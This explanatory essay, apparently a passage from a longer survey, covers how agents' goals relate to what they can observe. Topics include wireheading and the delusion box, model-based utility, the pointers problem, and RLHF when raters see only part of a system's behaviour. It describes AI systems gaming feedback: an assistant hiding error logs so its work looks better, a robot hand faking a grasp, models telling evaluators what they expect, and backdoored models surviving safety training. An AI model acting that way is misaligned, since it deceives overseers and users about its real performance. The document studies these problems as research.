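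Thorstad also argues that Turner and colleagues move too quickly from avoiding shutdown to taking resources from others, a step they offer only as a conjecture. An agent that wants to keep its options open may not want to disempower everyone else. Gallow points out that doing so could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

Thorstad also objects to how states are counted. In his example, the shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless sheep-counting states that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has 100 places to settle and the room still has two, the same counting implies that about 98% of goals favour Dreamland. Either designers could keep almost any agent harmless by offering it a place to count sheep, or a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as practically the same. The second is more plausible, but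 it means that we can infer little from the number of states until we know which differences between them matter to the agent.

Thorstad also questions why rearranged goals should tell us anything about a particular agent. Someone who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have had these values swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible actions creates many more rearrangements that favor crime, but doesn't make this person more likely to commit a crime. To predict behavior, we need to know how agents acquire their goals, which Turner's model leaves out.

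### Optimization at a distance

Wentworth also used distant goals to define what an agent does. A common approach draws a boundary around the agent in a causal graph, then counts outgoing arrows as actions and incoming arrows as observations. This makes actions of the collisions between air molecules and a person's skin and hair, which few people would call actions. The boundary is also unclear, since drivers often treat the car as part of themselves. And if any boundary is allowed, a rock counts as an agent that perfectly achieves its goal of doing whatever it does.

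His remedy, "optimization at a distance", is to consider only agents that steer things far from themselves, through many layers in between. The agent's actions are then the summary that passes from it to the target, and its observations are the summary that passes back. When someone phones friends to arrange a party next week, the date and place affect the party, but the exact sound waves of the call don't. The action is therefore the choice of date and place, and it is the same whether we draw the agent's boundary at the speaker's lips or at the phone, because the same information crosses both.

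Wentworth considered an objection to this. We can always translate a goal about a distant Y into a goal about the agent's own action a:

u′(a) = E[u(Y) | do(a)]

If a switch turns on a distant lamp 90% of the time and the lamp is worth 10 units when it is on and 0 otherwise, flipping the switch is worth 9 units. An onlooker could describe the agent as simply wanting to flip the switch. Wentworth replied that a goal about nearby things can't generally be translated into a goal about distant ones. The indifference result shows why. If 0.93 and 0.97 volts have the same distant effects, no distant goal can explain an agent that gives up utility to get 0.97 instead of 0.93. When the effects differ slightly, a distant goal can explain this only if the utility given up is no larger than the utility range times the total variation distance between the two distributions of effects.

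This rules out some goals, but it doesn't identify agents. A rock gives up nothing to get any outcome, so its behavior is compatible with a distant goal that gives every outcome the same utility. Wentworth acknowledged that he hadn't yet shown that some systems optimize at a distance and others don't. Adam Shimi, who had first suggested the idea to him, thought it was easy to tell a rock from a person but much harder to recognize an agent that pursues its goal badly. Another reader mentioned bacteria, which swim towards food by following chemicals that are already touching them. Their behavior seems purposeful, although the target is close in both space and time.

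The definition also needs a causal summary. *The Telephone Theorem* describes which information survives over many layers, but information can survive without giving anyone control, as with the barometer.

### When the goal selects the description

In Wentworth's account, noise and distance determine the summary f(X), and goals then depend on that summary. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) starts instead with the goal, which determines how an agent describes the world. Someone who only wants to walk to the park can treat all the routes there as equivalent. If they also want coffee on the way, they have to distinguish the routes that pass the café from those that don't.

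They call such groups "telic states", from the Greek word for an end or purpose. The idea comes from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that people class different objects together because the objects serve the same purpose. For example, a thirsty person may class several different objects as cups because they can all hold a drink.

Formally, an experience is a sequence of actions and observations, and a way of behaving gives each possible experience a probability. A goal is a ranking of these probability distributions, and a telic state is a set of distributions with equal rank. For the coffee drinker, two ways of choosing a route are equivalent if they are equally likely to pass the café and reach the park.

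A small change can break an exact tie here, as it can for sufficient summaries. *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin, 2024) therefore treats two distributions as equivalent if their chances of success differ by no more than a tolerance ε. As stated, this rule doesn't divide the distributions into separate groups. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, distributions with success chances of 50% and 58% are equivalent, as are those with 58% and 66%, but those with 50% and 66% are not.

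The worked example avoids the problem by using fixed thresholds. A walker takes 30 random steps along a line and wants to finish near +2 (the good region) rather than −2 (the bad region). The ways of walking fall into three groups: those that favour the good region by at least 10 percentage points, those that favour the bad region by as much, and the rest. When the good region moves to 2.5, the first group becomes too different from the walker's usual behaviour to reach in one change of limited size. An algorithm then adds an intermediate group that the walker can reach first. The walker's description of its options changes because its goal is new and its ability to adapt is limited, while the line and the rules of movement stay the same.

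The two accounts are compatible when goals concern only distant things. States with the same f(X) have the same distant effects, so they are equivalent for every distant goal. A particular goal may also group states with different f(X), as in the example of the park and the routes. So f(X) limits the detail that any distant goal can depend on, and the particular goal determines which of that detail matters.

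Amir and colleagues give the example of a busy road. Someone who wants to cross needs to know the pedestrian signal, while someone who wants a taxi needs to know which cars are free. Both facts are visible from the pavement, so a summary that serves every goal has to keep both, though each person can ignore one. An agent whose goals may change has a reason to keep the larger summary.

Amir and colleagues disagree with Wentworth about how much the environment determines an agent's description of it. Amir and colleagues hold that telic states need not approximate the environment's true structure, and that the environment only limits the experiences an agent can have. Wentworth hopes that the environment will lead different agents to similar descriptions. When agents' goals are about distant things, the environment at least limits their descriptions to the same set of details, but an agent that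 cares about X itself can use details that never get past the blanket.

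## Goals about details that cannot be seen

An agent that cares only about distant things can ignore details that never affect them, but many goals are about things the agent can't see. For example, a person may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is happy, even though no news arrives and nothing the person does will make a difference.

This example separates what a goal is about, what evidence the agent can use, and what the agent can affect. A Markov blanket limits the evidence, because an agent outside it can learn no more about X than the blanket carries. Sometimes it also limits what the agent can affect. For example, someone at a keyboard can turn a transistor on but can't choose between 0.93 and 0.97 volts. The two limits can differ. An astronomer can see a star but not move it, and people who bury a time capsule choose its contents but never see who opens it.

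A Markov blanket does not limit what a goal can be about. A utility function can take any variable as its input, whether or not the agent observes it.

### What an inspection is worth

Suppose an agent's utility U depends on X, but the agent learns only f(X). An outcome with the summary c is then worth, on average,

V(c) = E[U(X) | f(X) = c]

As long as the agent can't get better evidence, it chooses exactly as if its real goal were V, which depends only on the summary. This assumes that the agent's choices don't change the mixture of hidden states behind each summary.

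Better evidence distinguishes the two goals. Suppose a watch in a sealed case contains either its original mechanism or a replica, with equal probability. A collector values the watch at 1 if the mechanism is original and 0 if it is a replica. A dealer wants to sell the watch to buyers who can't see inside and will pay 0.5 for any watch that looks like this one. Either can swap it for another watch worth 0.6 to both.

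| | Collector | Dealer |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the watch without looking inside | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Replace it without looking inside | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Look inside, then choose | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Most it is worth paying to look | 0.2 | 0 |

Without an inspection, the collector and the dealer both replace the watch. With a perfect inspection, the collector keeps an original, which is worth 1, and replaces a replica, which yields 0.6, for an average of 0.8. The dealer gains nothing from the inspection, because buyers will pay the same price whatever it finds.

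A less reliable inspection is worth less to the collector. If it is right 90% of the time, the collector can expect 0.75 and should pay at most 0.15. If it is right 60% of the time or less, it is worthless, because even after a favourable result the sealed watch is no better a choice than the replacement.

The two also differ if a watchmaker offers to fit an original mechanism and reseal the case before anyone can check. The collector should pay up to 0.4 for this, because the watch would then be worth 1, compared with 0.6 from replacing it. The dealer should again pay nothing. An agent can therefore have a reason to change a detail it will never see.

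### How far away a goal is

In *Locality of goals* (2020), Adam Shimi proposed measuring how far from a system one must look to check whether it has achieved its goal. The further one must look, the less local the goal. "My sensor reads 23" is about as local as a goal can be, "the room is at 23 °C" is less local, and "nobody in the world dies of cancer" is much less local.

Shimi took the thermostat example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. If someone connected a simple thermostat to a water tank or a train, it could regulate the water level or the train's speed instead of temperature. Its goal is therefore, at most, about the state of its sensor. But Dennett argued that a thermostat with a camera, a record of its location and the ability to reason about temperature would respond to being moved, and that it would make sense to say its goal was about the heat in one particular room.

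Shimi also reported a classification by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, in which a goal can depend on the environment or on the system's input, output or internal state. Many goals depend on more than one of these, but a robot that only twitches has a goal about its output, and a person who wants only to feel good has a goal about an internal state.

Wentworth stated his argument about distant goals in a comment on Shimi's essay, and noted that it depends on the distance from X to the goal, whereas Shimi measured from the agent to the goal. Someone on Earth who wants the plasma in a distant star to form a particular pattern has a very non-local goal in Shimi's sense. But if X is the state of that plasma, the goal is about X itself, so Wentworth's indifference result doesn't apply.

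Another reader pointed out that the distance depends on events. For example, "Keep this room above 23 degrees" is a local goal until someone moves the room to another continent. Shimi's measure also gives the same value to a goal about one vase on the far side of the galaxy as to a goal about the whole galaxy.

A system can have goals about its environment even though it can only check its inputs, internal state and outputs. The same reader objected that this limit rules out such goals, but it restricts only the system's evidence, not what its goals can be about. Holding a match to the thermostat's sensor would satisfy a goal about the reading but wouldn't help achieve a goal about the room's temperature. A system with a goal about the room has a reason to avoid the match, and to look for a second thermometer if it suspects that the first is wrong.

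### Sensor readings and modelled worlds

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, examined what happens when utility depends only on observations. They imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace the signals from the world with signals of its own choice before they reach its sensors. They then considered four idealized agents:

- A reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. It sets the box to show a reward of 1 forever.
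- A goal-seeking agent wants a certain sequence of observations as soon as possible. It uses the box to produce the sequence if that is quicker than achieving it in the world.
- A prediction-seeking agent wants to predict its next observation correctly. It makes the box produce an easily predictable sequence.
- A knowledge-seeking agent wants observations that rule out as many theories of its environment as possible. It avoids constant use of the box, which would block its view of the rest of the world.

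The first agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists to start using it. If its average reward without the box is r, Ring and Orseau's argument implies that it will start using the box by the time its confidence that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r). For an average reward of 0.6, this is about 71%. They described their results as statements with supporting arguments, not full proofs.

Researchers call this behaviour wireheading, after experiments in which rats neglected to eat so they could activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres. Wireheading is the main objection to a utility function defined on sensor readings. False readings satisfy the agent's goal as well as true ones do, so the agent isn't making a mistake.

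In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed defining utility on a model of the world instead. He gave the example of his dogs. He couldn't see or hear them, so he concluded that they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cared about their real condition, so he had a reason to avoid illusions about it.

Hibbard's agent first finds the most probable model q of its environment, given its history h of actions and observations. It then averages its utility over the hidden states z that the model allows:

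u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z)

This is the same kind of average as V, with the agent's whole history as the summary. Unlike the dealer, Hibbard's agent recalculates the average whenever it receives new evidence.

In his first example, the environment has three two-valued variables. The agent observes two of them and earns 1 whenever its action matches the third. The variables follow a fixed rule, except that one of them has a 1% chance of taking the opposite value at each step. An agent that keeps observing can work out the hidden variable every time. If it uses the delusion box, it misses these random changes and its guesses become less accurate, until after a hundred steps its best guess would be right only about 66% of the time. The agent therefore leaves the box alone because, like the collector, it does better when it can see what it is choosing.

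Hibbard acknowledged that he had argued from examples, not proved a general theorem. The result also depends on uncertainty. In a completely predictable environment, an agent that has learned the correct model doesn't need further observations, so it loses nothing by using the box.

Defining utility on the state of the world does not always prevent self-delusion either. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that some such utility functions directly assign high utility to it. The state of the world includes the agent's sensors, so "the sensor shows the maximum reward" is also a goal about the world.

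The main objection to model-based utility is that the model may be wrong. On his web page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he adds that even a model without serious errors is approximate, so a utility function calculated from it only approximates what the designers intended.

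If the agent has to learn its model, the designers must describe what they want before they know which variables the model will contain. In Hibbard's example, the description was "the environment variable that is not observed", which happened to fit exactly one variable. If the goal is "John Smith is healthy", the agent has to find parts of its model that correspond to John Smith and to his health, and it has no usable goal if nothing matches.

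### The pointers problem

People's values raise the same difficulty. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth argued that people value things in their own models of the world, and that it is unclear what, if anything, those things correspond to outside the models. Trees, cars and other people are latent variables, because a person infers them from light and sound. The evidence may never determine the true values of these variables. A smile, for example, doesn't prove that someone is happy.

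Wentworth wants other people to be happy, not merely to look happy to him. Tricking him into thinking they are happy would raise his estimate of his utility, but not his utility itself.

He models a person as an agent that maximizes expected utility in a causal graph too large to work through in full. Such an agent never has to calculate its whole utility, only how utility changes with the variables its actions influence. It can therefore value the happiness of people it will never meet or even think about. None of its choices affects those people, so an observer who recorded everything the agent did would not know whether it cared about them.

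The problem is harder when a person values the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, no variable in the world corresponds to this goal, however much evidence anyone collects. An AI system that tries to help this person may make bad predictions if it uses the person's model, but a better model has no ghosts in it, so part of the person's utility function has no input.

Some variables do seem to correspond to something in the world. Wentworth's example is "tree", a pattern that appears in many places, so examining one tree provides information about others. Even an alien with a very different model could find this pattern useful for prediction. Natural latents make this idea more precise because, under certain conditions, another agent's model must also determine them. This partly explains what "tree" corresponds to, but it doesn't explain what "ghost" would correspond to.

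Wentworth also describes how the problem could affect an AI system that learns people's values by asking them. Suppose the system has people rank several possible worlds from pictures of each world. In some of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. People rank a world low if its pictures show mass graves, but they don't notice the genocide if the pictures show something else. The system may infer that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news.

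### Feedback from someone who sees only part

In Wentworth's example, the people giving feedback see only a summary, f(X), of each world, so they can base rewards only on f(X). If two ways of behaving produce the same summaries equally often, they get the same average reward, even if they differ in other ways.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells a real case of this problem from a 2017 project by Dario Amodei and colleagues. People watched pairs of video clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the clip in which it came closer to grasping a ball. The hand learned to stop in front of the ball, where it appeared from the camera's position to be grasping it. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth, the missing detail, easier to judge.

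The project used reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In RLHF, people compare examples of a system's behaviour, a program estimates a reward from their choices, and further training pushes the system towards behaviour with a high estimated reward. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what a system learns through RLHF when it can observe everything and the rater, the person giving feedback, can observe only part of it.

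Let x be the full sequence of events, o what the rater observes of it, and G(x) the sequence's true value to the rater. The rater's belief B(x | o) gives a probability to each sequence that could lie behind the observation. Lang and colleagues assume that the rater judges an observation by its average value under this belief:

V(o) = Σ B(x | o) · G(x)

The rater prefers o to o′ with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(V(o) − V(o′)))), where a larger β means more consistent choices. So if each x always produces the same observation, ordinary RLHF trains the system to maximize V, which measures how good its behaviour looks, instead of G.

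Their main example is an assistant that installs software on a user's computer. The rater sees only a log of the results, and the assistant can hide error messages from that log. Suppose the installation works half the time, and that a working installation is worth 2, a failure with a visible error −1, a hidden failure −2 and no attempt 0. If the log doesn't mention the installation at all, the rater thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure and a 75% chance that the assistant didn't try, so the rater gives such a log an expected value of −0.5.

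| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.5 |
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 0.75 |

RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors, although showing them is better for the user. If the rater thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 50%, hiding errors would look worse than showing them. Lang and colleagues calculated a similar threshold for their own version of the example, and their trained agents switched behaviour exactly at that threshold.

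This happens because the rater's belief stays the same while the assistant's behaviour changes. Once the assistant always hides its errors, every log that doesn't mention the installation comes from a hidden failure, so the 25% estimate is wrong. A perfectly rational rater who knew exactly how the assistant behaved would assign such logs a value of −2 and judge the assistant's average performance correctly.

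Lang and colleagues call the misleading improvement in the first example deceptive inflation. They also describe the opposite problem, overjustification. Suppose the assistant's normal log records only errors, so a successful installation leaves no trace. A suspicious rater may conclude that the assistant skipped the job. The assistant then learns to produce a long log that proves its success, even though the user would prefer not to read it.

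They prove that at least one of these problems occurs whenever RLHF with limited observations produces a worse policy than the best one. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation and that the best policy doesn't also look best to the rater. Let J be a policy's true average value and J_obs its average value to the rater. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) calls the difference J_obs − J the evaluation error. It equals the rater's average overestimation of outcomes minus their average underestimation. The trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so its evaluation error must be larger. Compared with the best policy, it must therefore increase overestimation, which is deceptive inflation, or decrease underestimation at the expense of true value, which is overjustification.

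### What remains ambiguous

A more sophisticated learner could take the rater's limited view into account. Suppose it knows exactly what the rater believes after every observation, and has unlimited feedback. Lang and colleagues prove that it can still determine the true values G only up to a constant and any function G′ for which

Σ B(x | o) · G′(x) = 0

for every observation o. G′ must also be a sum of rewards for individual states, as G is. Adding such a function to G doesn't change any of the rater's averages, so it doesn't change any of the rater's choices.

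In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error. Suppose that after seeing a success, the rater believes there is a 10% chance that error messages were off. If a success is worth 2 whether error messages were on or off, the average is 2. The average is also 2 if a success is worth 0 with error messages on and 20 with them off. No comparison of logs can distinguish these two sets of values, but a learner that adopted the second set would always turn off error messages.

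The ambiguity sometimes disappears because the same state can appear in several sequences, and a rater who can't judge its value from one may be able to judge it from another. In the example with the long log, the feedback determines the true values even though the rater can't always tell what happened.

Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated rater, using two settings for each. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a learner that knew the rater's beliefs found it in three of the four cases. In one of those three, the feedback was still ambiguous, and the researchers attribute the success to luck. The problems were very small, and the researchers could specify the rater's beliefs exactly.

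That is rarely possible for real raters, because nobody forms a probability distribution over everything a computer might have done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore assumes that people judge behaviour by a limited number of features, and generalizes the earlier result to beliefs about those features.

One of their examples has four features of computer code: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. A person scores four pieces of code. One contains a vulnerability, but the person doesn't notice it and sees only valid code. Since the person never believes there is a vulnerability, the scores are compatible with the person placing any value on vulnerabilities, including a positive one. A system trained on these scores could learn to add vulnerabilities on purpose.

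Adding a fifth piece of code, with a vulnerability that the person notices, removes the ambiguity. If the person gives 1 to the code that seems merely valid and −4 to valid code with a visible vulnerability, a vulnerability must be worth −5. The learner can then work out that the person should have given −4 to the code with the unnoticed vulnerability. The person still misjudges that code, but this does no harm because the learner knows about the mistake.

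More generally, the ambiguity disappears if the features of each possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the features the person believes are in the examples. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to represent people's features and beliefs when nobody can list them, but they leave testing this to future work.

In other cases, the learner has the limited view. For example, a chatbot reads a user's words but can't observe the user's mood or intentions. Two users may send the same message for different reasons, and a reward estimate based only on the message would treat them alike. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) instead bases the estimate on the learner's beliefs about the hidden state, given the whole conversation. The reward for an action is then its average over the possible hidden states under those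 beliefs.

They prove a limit on the error in the estimated reward, provided that the influence of earlier hidden states fades quickly enough and some other conditions hold. More comparisons from people shrink one part of the error, but they don't by themselves remove the part that comes from mistakes in the learner's model of the hidden state.

### Undetermined, not absent

It would be wrong to conclude that a system trained on summaries can care only about summaries. Suppose that training rewards a system according to r(f(X)), and let h(X) be a detail that f(X) omits. A system whose goal is r(f(X)) will do well in training. A system whose goal is

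r(f(X)) + k · h(X)

will do equally well for any number k, positive or negative, as long as the extra term never makes it give up any of the reward. The feedback leaves k undetermined, which is different from setting it to zero.

In a comment on Wentworth's argument about distant goals, Alexander Turner wrote that most rewards based on sensory readings can't distinguish between two futures in which the agent has power, one where people flourish and one where they perish. An agent with enough control over its sensors could obtain the same readings in both, so the reward gives it no reason to prefer either. Turner didn't prove this, and his comment is about the reward itself. A system trained on that reward might still have goals that depend on which future occurs.

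The system's preferences about a hidden detail may depend on how it started out, which patterns are easiest for it to learn and what it can perceive. The last factor matters because a system often perceives more than the person training it. Lang and Forré mention an experiment from 2024 in which a simulated overseer couldn't tell whether a system had reached a diamond, which was good, or a ghost, which was bad. The system learned to approach the ghost. The outcome can also be good. For example, a coding assistant whose trainer sees only test results might come to care whether its programs really work.

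Feedback is no longer neutral if the trainer makes systematic mistakes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent that answers questions, such as whether a piece of code is correct, and an evaluator who can't observe the truth. Even an honest evaluator can only reward answers that match its own best guess. The paper proves that a "robustly capable" agent will generalize in an undesirable way if the evaluator's errors follow a pattern the agent can learn. An agent that predicts the evaluator's opinion gets more reward than one that tells the truth, because the truthful agent loses reward whenever the evaluator is wrong.

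Later training doesn't necessarily remove a preference left by earlier training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers built language models to behave safely until a particular cue appeared. The hidden behaviour could survive several kinds of safety training. If the cue never appears during that training, a model with the hidden behaviour earns the same reward as a model without it.

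To settle a preference about a hidden detail, a trainer needs some feedback that depends on that detail. Lang and colleagues mention two ways to get it. One is to let people question the system about what it knows, but nobody yet has a reliable way to ensure the answers are true. The other is to combine many easy evaluations, based on partial information, with some more demanding ones in which people see everything. Whether the demanding evaluations are worth the effort depends, as it does for the collector, on how much the details matter and how often an inspection would change the decision.
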